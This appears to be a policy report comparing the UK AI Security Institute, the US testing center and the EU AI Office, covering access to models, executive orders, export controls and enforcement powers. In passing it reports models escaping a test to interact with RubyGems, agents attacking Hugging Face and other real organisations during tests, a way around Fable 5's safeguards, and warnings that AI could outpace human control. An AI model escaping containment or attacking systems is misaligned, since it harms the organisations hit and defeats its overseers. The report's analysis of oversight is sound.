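In September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), also used the institute's estimate of how quickly models' cyber abilities are growing in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*. He said the institute would supply evidence as the government considers whether to strengthen protections for autonomous AI in its cyber-security rules, including a forthcoming statutory code of practice. The institute's evidence may therefore shape legal requirements, even though the institute has no legal powers. Those requirements would mainly apply to organisations that run essential services, such as hospitals and energy companies, and much less to the developers whose models the institute tests.

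### When a developer says no

As early as 2024, the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was supposed to be a focus of its work. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused, since refusing went against what companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit.

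The more serious case came in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised it in the Commons. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Three months earlier, ministers had cited the institute's access to Anthropic's models as proof that Britain was "not a bystander". Anthropic had also paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks that summer, but it is unclear whether the two decisions were connected.

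Access can also be brief. The cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days. If the institute had access only for those days, it could run automated tests and do some expert probing, but it could not run its studies with human volunteers, which take weeks.

Without legal powers, the institute's one sanction is to say publicly that a company refused. But it also needs access to that company's next model, so it has a strong reason to keep quiet. MPs brought the 2024 refusals to public attention, and a newspaper did so in 2026. Parliament probably shouldn't rely on the institute to volunteer how often developers refuse.

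### The ten gaps

In October 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI security risks. It heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions, including about how they work with UK AISI (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The institute appeared last, with senior officials. The committee agreed its report within a month and published it on 18 November.

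The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) begins with the economic argument that Britain will benefit from AI only if people use it widely, that they will use it only if they trust it, and that this year's incidents have damaged that trust. The committee calls the institute's work "invaluable" and says voluntary cooperation made it possible. But it also lists ten gaps, and says cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

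| What the committee found missing or too weak | What this means in practice |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | UK AISI judged GPT-6.2 Astra against a "Critical" threshold that OpenAI had written |
| Legal powers of access to models | A developer can refuse a test |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Outsiders can check only what the company shows them |
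| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Companies decide how to confine models they haven't released |
| Proof of safety before release | A developer can launch a model without it |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Britain relied on OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose their incidents this summer |
| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | The government can't stop a launch it thinks unsafe |
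| Safeguards for irreversible release | Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them |
| Liability and redress | People whom a model harms may struggle to get compensation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees who reveal a danger take a personal risk |

The most important powers UK AISI lacks are a right to access models and the power to block their release. A right of access would have settled the dispute over Anthropic's model in September. It would have made no difference to GPT-6.2 Astra, which the institute tested and which OpenAI launched within days, despite rating its cyber abilities "Critical". The launch may well have been reasonable, since the public version has safeguards, but no British official had the power to prevent it.

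A power to stop a model is also little use until somebody decides how much risk is too much, which is presumably why the committee put definitions first. Deciding will be hard because, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Companies largely decide for themselves at present, but the committee says government should decide, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers.

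The committee says that UK AISI "is not a regulator". If Parliament did create a right of access or a power to stop a model, there is a good practical reason to give it to a different body. Engineers at a company will talk more freely to a tester who wants to understand the model than to an official who may fine them. Separation only partly solves this, because the regulator would need technical evidence and the institute has the people who can produce it. Developers will treat the institute as an arm of the regulator if it shares its results, but if it doesn't, the regulator will have to build a second testing team in a field where the institute already has trouble matching private salaries.

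The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had taken a different approach in September, focusing on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, and called for a new oversight body. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, describes a proposed overseer "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain, a much wider job than checking a few frontier models.

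### The case for leaving things voluntary

The governing Labour Party pledged in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie quotes this pledge in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and admits that the argument for it in 2024 relied heavily on abilities that models didn't yet have. He thinks Mythos settled the matter by finding thousands of previously unknown security flaws.

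Ministers have not moved that far. When an MP asked in May 2026 whether voluntary commitments were enough, a minister replied that existing regulations already apply to AI at the point of use, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief. He also pointed to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Regulation at the point of use works reasonably well for a biased hiring tool, because there is an employer in Britain to hold responsible, but it works badly for a model that helps a criminal abroad break into a hospital's network.

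On 4 September a House of Commons committee chair asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Narayan's statement three days later listed, among other activity, £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents with AI agents, but it proposed no AI bill or new legal duties for developers. He argued that thorough monitoring and existing good practice in security would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents, including one of the institute's own.

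That argument can be used for or against regulation. If known precautions would have worked, Britain may not need a new regulatory system to discover better ones. But the companies knew, or could have known, about the precautions and didn't take them, which is the usual reason for making a precaution compulsory.

On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It wants to work with them on good practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. This statement is about the institute's own role and does not imply opposition to regulation. A regulator could still make some of the institute's technical methods compulsory.

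The strongest objections to compulsion concern trust and speed. Today a developer may hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off because it expects help in return. Under a legal duty, the same company might send only the minimum required, after its lawyers have checked it, and contest any finding that could delay a launch. A test that now starts within days could take months to arrange. A statute that named particular tests would also be out of date almost at once. UK AISI built its hardest cyber range to last, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run. The committee accepts part of this argument and says regulation will have to become more flexible.

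The speed objection is a good reason to keep technical detail out of an Act, but a weak one against a simple right of access. The trust objection depends on how companies would behave, and the evidence is mixed. They have cooperated generously when it suited them, but voluntary cooperation is least reliable when a company has the most to lose from a test, which may be when the public most needs one. A legal right that officials seldom used could preserve voluntary cooperation and still give them a way to get access when a company refused.

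A harder problem is that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee describes them as beyond "the UK's jurisdictional reach". Britain could make access to a model a condition of selling it to British customers. A company might comply, or it might launch later in Britain than elsewhere, which would also hurt British users and businesses. The condition wouldn't apply to a model that a company uses only internally in California.

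### The letter of 29 November

This last problem became more pressing at the end of November, when the institute's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day, Burnham read two passages from the letter to the Commons Liaison Committee in answer to a question from Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee. Byrne published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

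The directors wrote that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far this will go, but said it might reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without any human involvement. Their main conclusion, about which they also remained "highly uncertain", was that AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" and that serious harm might result. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that there is "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

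Some of the coverage made the letter sound firmer than this. The Straits Times quotes the institute as saying that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript Burnham says this himself, commenting on the passage he had just read. The passages that became widely known are warnings and contain no request for legal powers.

Burnham replied on the day he published the letter, in Parliament and in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair, and said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would rest on four principles:

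- Humans keep control of AI systems, and can tell when something is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
- AI serves good purposes, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also offered its expertise to other countries.

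This was a lot of influence for an organisation with no legal powers. Its directors sent a letter on a Sunday, and by Monday afternoon the prime minister had made it the basis of his policy. But the policy doesn't change the institute's legal position. Burnham "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Byrne told him that the principles echoed much of the committee's report, and the second and third do correspond to the gaps the report identified in incident reporting and verification. But Burnham didn't propose a British law giving anyone the right to see a model or the power to stop one.

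Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's published work. Burnham answered that he had been talking directly to the leading companies, and that some people there were worried and thought intervention was needed. He had spoken the previous Saturday to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute's origin to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the same three men, and British policy still depends heavily on their willingness to talk to the prime minister.

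Their worry does weaken the argument that compulsion would destroy trust, since they are asking for intervention themselves. They may, however, want an international agreement that also binds their competitors, rather than a British statute. That preference would make sense for the danger described in the letter, because AI that helps to build its successor does so inside the company, long before there is a product for Britain to admit or refuse. A British right to test models before release would come too late, and a British power to halt deployment would apply in Britain rather than where the models are developed. Either power might still be worth having for risks from released models, such as cyber-attacks. Oversight of what happens inside the laboratories will need the agreement of the companies or of the governments where they are based, above all the American government.

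## What happened to the US testing center's authority and its public reports?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models within ninety minutes. British officials have no such power, and neither does the US testing center, although it is part of the same department. That same month, an executive order put other agencies in charge of testing models' cyber abilities, and officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its reports.

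### Access by agreement

The center has depended on companies' consent from the start. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the research arm of Congress, notes that these agreements didn't provide for telling the public about the tests and didn't include every frontier developer. The center did publish reports, but officials could later stop them without breaking the agreements, which didn't require any.

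In May 2026 the government announced that it would test more models before release, which *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* calls a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off policy. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to security tests. The Commerce Department later deleted its web page about the deal. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, the link first led to an error message and then to the center's website, and neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. None of the three companies announced a change to the agreement, but the deletion left the public without the department's own account of what they had agreed to.

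### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order is largely about defending computer systems against attack, but Section 3 deals with testing new models. It gave three departments 60 days to set up the testing process: the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA, which handles electronic intelligence) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency). They had to consult several other officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. The order never mentions the center itself.

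Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure models' advanced cyber abilities, and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This category is narrower than the usual meaning of "frontier model" because it depends only on cyber ability. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The center's work on biological and chemical risks is therefore unaffected, at least on paper.

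The director of the NSA decides whether a model counts as covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cyber-security agency and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. The director doesn't have to consult NIST, so the Commerce Department has a say in designing the process but no guaranteed say in that decision. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they can share very little.

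Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. They might include power companies or banks that need time to strengthen their defences.

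The clause counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which may come before the public release. Some news reports instead describe them as the period before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three. A full month would still be valuable, and much longer than the four days that UK AISI's cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted.

Under clause (c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials can't cite the section to make a company wait for approval. But the clause doesn't limit any other law, and Section 5 preserves each department's existing legal authority. The Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days after the signing.

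The Congressional Research Service saw weaknesses in the voluntary design. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also funds the work from existing budgets rather than new money.

### The models that Anthropic withdrew

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. A company that can't quickly check its users' nationality has no other way to exclude every foreign national.

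The directive came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the department relied on controls meant for national security. The government had never used this authority to control access to an AI model, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit over the secrecy of the testing rules. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation and advised developers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

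The letter didn't specify the security concern, so the fullest account of the reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing them down. The company understood that somebody had shown the government a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had uncovered a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It also said that the US government and UK AISI had helped test the safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. If this is right, a company can cooperate with government testers for weeks and still suddenly lose its product because of a demonstration from outside that testing.

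The restrictions lasted 18 days. The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of trusted partners, without publishing their names or how it had chosen them. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic worked with officials to strengthen the models' security. The bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June (Reuters, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026).

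The bureau both imposed and removed the controls, so export officials rather than the technical testers hold the American power to stop a model. That power is also crude, because export controls depend on who receives a technology. A company that could reliably identify its American customers could have kept serving them, however dangerous the model was.

The episode also makes the word "voluntary" in the executive order harder to take at face value. A developer deciding in July whether to cooperate knew that the same government could take its models off the market in an evening. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension would affect companies' compliance. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Protect Democracy's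 complaint also alleges that OpenAI made a private agreement in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. It makes this allegation "on information and belief", meaning that the group thinks it is true but doesn't claim to know it first-hand.

Anthropic didn't object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted that power to come from a statute, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under such a statute, someone would have to establish the technical facts, and the center would be an obvious candidate.

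### The halt on public reports

On 9 June, a week after the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, in which unnamed sources said the pause would apply while the government implemented the order. Hsiao describes them as multiple people familiar with the matter. The claim that officials ordered a pause depends on these unnamed sources, although what the center has published since mostly fits it.

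Some reports still came out during the halt. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report, is dated 8 July, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out later that month. Both are about Chinese models, which suggests that the halt mainly covers American ones. Scale AI has also published the DualChem results it produced with the center. But the only public government test of GPT-6.2 Astra is the British one.

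One of the first objections in Congress came from Republican Senator Ted Budd. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) contains his letter of 30 June to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. Budd supported the NSA's new role and wanted the center to work alongside the NSA. He argued that open findings help other researchers and benchmark developers, and that the center's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked for publication "to the extent possible", which would allow the center to keep dangerous details secret.

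Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August. He asked why the center had lost two directors and removed documents about its testing agreements, and why officials had blocked its reports. He also complained that the center no longer published findings on propaganda in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own AI plan. He gave Lutnick until 1 September to reply.

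### The framework and the lawsuit

The three departments finished the voluntary framework by the deadline of 1 August, but the White House didn't publish it. On 3 August, according to Protect Democracy, an unnamed official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), which cites three unnamed sources, reports that only participating companies would see the details. The article also notes that the executive order doesn't require publication. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished as of 10 September.

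This left other companies, researchers and allied governments guessing how the process worked. Axios couldn't establish whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". When rules are both secret and voluntary, outsiders can't tell whether a company has followed them, or even agreed to them.

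On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records with certain exemptions. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal basis for the scheme, but not for the classified benchmark or the threshold. On 1 September it sued four federal bodies, including the National Cyber Director's office and the export-control bureau. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's view that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get them first, without oversight from Congress or the public.

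In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, which the government refused in full on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter and its index of the 30 records, which total 60 pages.

| What the government withheld | Date | Pages | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber-security information, and privileged advice |
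| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same 2015 law, and confidential business information |

Even without the documents, the index shows that the government was naming trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were making these decisions before they had finished the rules. The government cites an early draft of an executive order as the record of the scheme's legal authority, and says the draft is privileged. A voluntary scheme may need little legal authority, because an agency can accept what a company freely offers. Legal authority matters more if companies take part because they fear an export order.

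The national-security reason is also hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which described the framework as unclassified. The exemption protects classified information, and the letter says that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified some or all of the framework afterwards, or the official may have been imprecise. A judge could settle this, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November. The September agreement about which records to look for wasn't necessarily a promise to release them, although The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presents the refusal as a retreat from that agreement.

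### Who runs the center

The center lost two directors between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job in April after four days. Khanna writes that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, though their belief does not establish the reason. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned on 20 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on the record, but Quartz (2026) found that the department gave no reason. Khanna's letter cites press reports that the White House had forced Fall out.

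Arvind Raman, who had been director of NIST only since June, also became acting director of the center. The department promised a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in early November that the center still didn't have one.

The center's lack of a leader is made worse by its budget of $10 million a year, because it needs someone to argue for more. Running a task like Zero Energy 3,000 times would cost half a million dollars, a twentieth of the annual budget. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. This is an unusual request from a company whose models the center tests, though a company that expects to be tested anyway has good reason to prefer competent testers.

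Officially, the center still belongs to NIST and the Commerce Department. Whom it answers to in practice is less clear, and most of the evidence comes from people who wouldn't give their names:

- Two former officials told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices.
- A White House official told The Information that three senior people from the center would move to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.
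- A senior Commerce official told the same outlet that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, which would have been around April.

Reuters relayed the second and third claims on 12 October, but couldn't immediately reach the White House or the department for comment. The accounts come from different people and support the same conclusion, which makes them more credible. Budd's letter is also consistent with them, since he addressed his request about a Commerce Department unit to Kratsios and Cairncross, though he may have chosen them for their roles in the executive order. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government, so the center may now have to satisfy more people.

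### The case for secrecy and closeness

There is a good argument for keeping the cyber benchmark secret. A detailed public report on which model is best at breaking into networks could help criminals choose one, and developers could train their models on published test questions. Companies may also share more if they know their customer lists and security weaknesses will stay private. A list of trusted partners could help a hostile state by showing it where to look for early copies of powerful models.

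These arguments are much weaker for the framework. Protect Democracy wants to know who may take part and how officials choose them, which would tell an attacker little about how to break into anything. The government has also shown the framework to a group of competing companies, so those who still haven't seen it include Congress, smaller developers and the customers of firms that may or may not have early access. Early access to the best model is a commercial advantage, and outsiders can't check whether officials are awarding it fairly. Protect Democracy contrasts this with OpenAI, which published a 37-page report within about six weeks of its models' attack on Hugging Face and let two independent groups publish their own analysis.

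When the center keeps its results secret, the public can't tell whether it found a serious problem that the company then fixed, or never looked. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but ABC News reported that his administration hadn't said how it would monitor them. The center could publish a model's overall results and withhold the questions and attack methods, as UK AISI often does.

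The case for closeness to the White House is more practical. The White House official who spoke to The Information blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders nearer to the people making AI decisions. Some people also think closeness could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both arguments are reasonable, since the executive order gives a dozen or so officials a role in testing, and a ten-million-dollar unit inside a standards agency is easy to ignore.

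Critics worry that White House officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. The danger is greater if the reports about Kratsios and Cairncross are right, because both men have formal roles in the testing process and Cairncross's office is defending the framework's secrecy in court. If the center found that a model they had helped through the process was dangerous, it would have to tell them first. This is a good reason for outside assessors to do some of the checking.

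However, an institute can be close to power and still publish critical findings. UK AISI's leaders write directly to the prime minister, and the institute publishes unflattering results about American models and reports its own mistakes. The American center would be in a much stronger position if it could publish such findings too, even if it never gained the power to stop a model.

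## What changes when the evaluator has legal powers, as in the European Union?

The EU AI Office can demand access to developers' models, while UK AISI and the US center have to ask for it. A developer that refuses the office risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The office gained this power on 2 August 2026. By early December, as far as the public knows, it had used only its mildest power, requesting information.

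These powers come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, explains that the member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive, share enforcement. Only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The most advanced of these count as models "with systemic risk". Their developers must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyber-attacks, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights.

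### The four powers

The European Commission publishes the current text of the Act online. Article 91 covers requests for information, Article 92 covers evaluations, Article 93 covers changes to a model or its removal from the market, and Article 101 covers fines.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | It needs them to check that a developer complies with the Act | The request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline |
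| Evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92) | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level | The office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit |
| Request safety measures (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | The article names no separate trigger | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
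| Fine a developer (Article 101) | The developer broke the rules, withheld information or access, or ignored a requested measure, through intent or negligence | The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and hear the developer |

Oddly, the Commission has to evaluate a model before it can request safety measures against a systemic risk, but Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before a withdrawal, which is the harshest measure. A court would presumably still want good evidence that a withdrawal was proportionate.

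Developers have had to follow the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus then delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Commission's edition of the Act marks the Omnibus changes and shows none in these four articles.

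The more important change for evaluation came on 10 August, when the European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect. They let the Commission demand a model's weights and source code, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the tests, which helps keep the questions secret.

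### The scientific panel

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the European Commission. They serve renewable two-year terms, and the Commission says most of them work in academia. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, and it met in person for the first time on 23 November.

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows one when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert has to set out the facts and the panel's reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), it also needs the votes of a simple majority of members, which means at least 31 of the 60. The Commission may then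 use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

Developers can show that they meet their duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. The Commission says most relevant developers have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories are supposed to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. After release, they are also supposed to give some outside evaluators free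 access to the most capable versions of their models.

The developer picks the evaluator under the Code, whereas the Commission does under Article 92. The Code probably leads to many more tests, since it applies to each new model without the Commission having to start a case. The Commission must also take into account a developer's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

### If a developer refuses access

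Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion releases a model that seems unusually good at breaking into networks, and doesn't want the Commission to test it.

1. The AI Office requests the developer's own test results under Article 91. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The company sends a vague summary.
2. The office decides that this is insufficient and consults the AI Board. The Board can object, but it has no veto.
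3. The Commission adopts a decision demanding access, for example to a version without safeguards, within two weeks. The developer can challenge this decision at once, because Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, a law firm's copy of the Act's preamble, provides for the Court of Justice of the European Union to review every Commission decision under the Act. A challenge doesn't suspend the decision unless the judges agree to suspend it.
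4. The developer lets the deadline pass. The Commission opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings. The developer can see the evidence against it, with some confidential parts removed, and has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages.
5. The Commission decides whether to impose a fine, which could be as high as €600 million. Refusing access is a ground for a fine in itself, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous.
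6. The developer takes the fine to court. The judges can cancel it or reduce it, but they can also increase it.

The Commission could collect a €600 million fine and still not have tested the model. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow until a company complies, but it sets no rate for them. A rich enough company might therefore prefer to pay rather than comply.

The Commission's better option is probably to keep the model off the European market. It could request a withdrawal under Article 93. If the danger is urgent, the July rules also let it order interim measures, including a block on making the model available, before it opens proceedings. These measures require a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and a prima facie (at first sight) finding that the developer broke the Act. A developer might argue that procedural rules can't create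 a power this strong, and the courts haven't settled the point.

Either measure would give the company a reason to cooperate but, like a British condition of sale, wouldn't apply to a model the company uses only internally outside Europe. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points to another weakness, which is that a developer can say it has shut down the offending model and moved to a different one.

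### What the office has done since August

The office had first spent a year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where they aren't enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers with systemic-risk models got extra questions. The subjects included security, monitoring after release and whether developers allow independent outside testing, so the office is at least checking on the kind of evaluation the Code asks for.

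In the harder case, agents attacked real organisations during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer. Both companies had given the office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. This is roughly the first step of the hypothetical case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

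The duty to report incidents has had mixed results. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to its earlier story that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act about the attack on Hugging Face. But Soares writes that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to file a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

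Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that it is essentially "product legislation", focused on the moment when a company puts something on the market. The Commission holds that the duties for the most advanced models begin with the large pre-training run, long before release. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

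The Commission's reading better suits a law meant to prevent loss of control, since a model can escape before anybody sells it. But Gori is right that the withdrawal power fits this situation badly, because a company can't withdraw a model it never released. If the courts side with the sceptics, the office will have strong powers over released models but very weak ones over models still inside the laboratories.

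### Do the powers outrun the skill?

The office has a small technical staff for the more than 30 developers it has to supervise. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people. Pisonero Hernández, of the news agency Agence Europe, reported around the same time that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The two counts probably cover slightly different groups.

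A right to inspect a model's weights is of little use to an evaluator who doesn't know how to analyze them. Even UK AISI needed an outside firm's help to build Zero Energy, and the EU AI Office has not published a comparable test. If the Office evaluated a model badly and found no problems, the result could be worse than no test, because the developer could cite it as an official finding.

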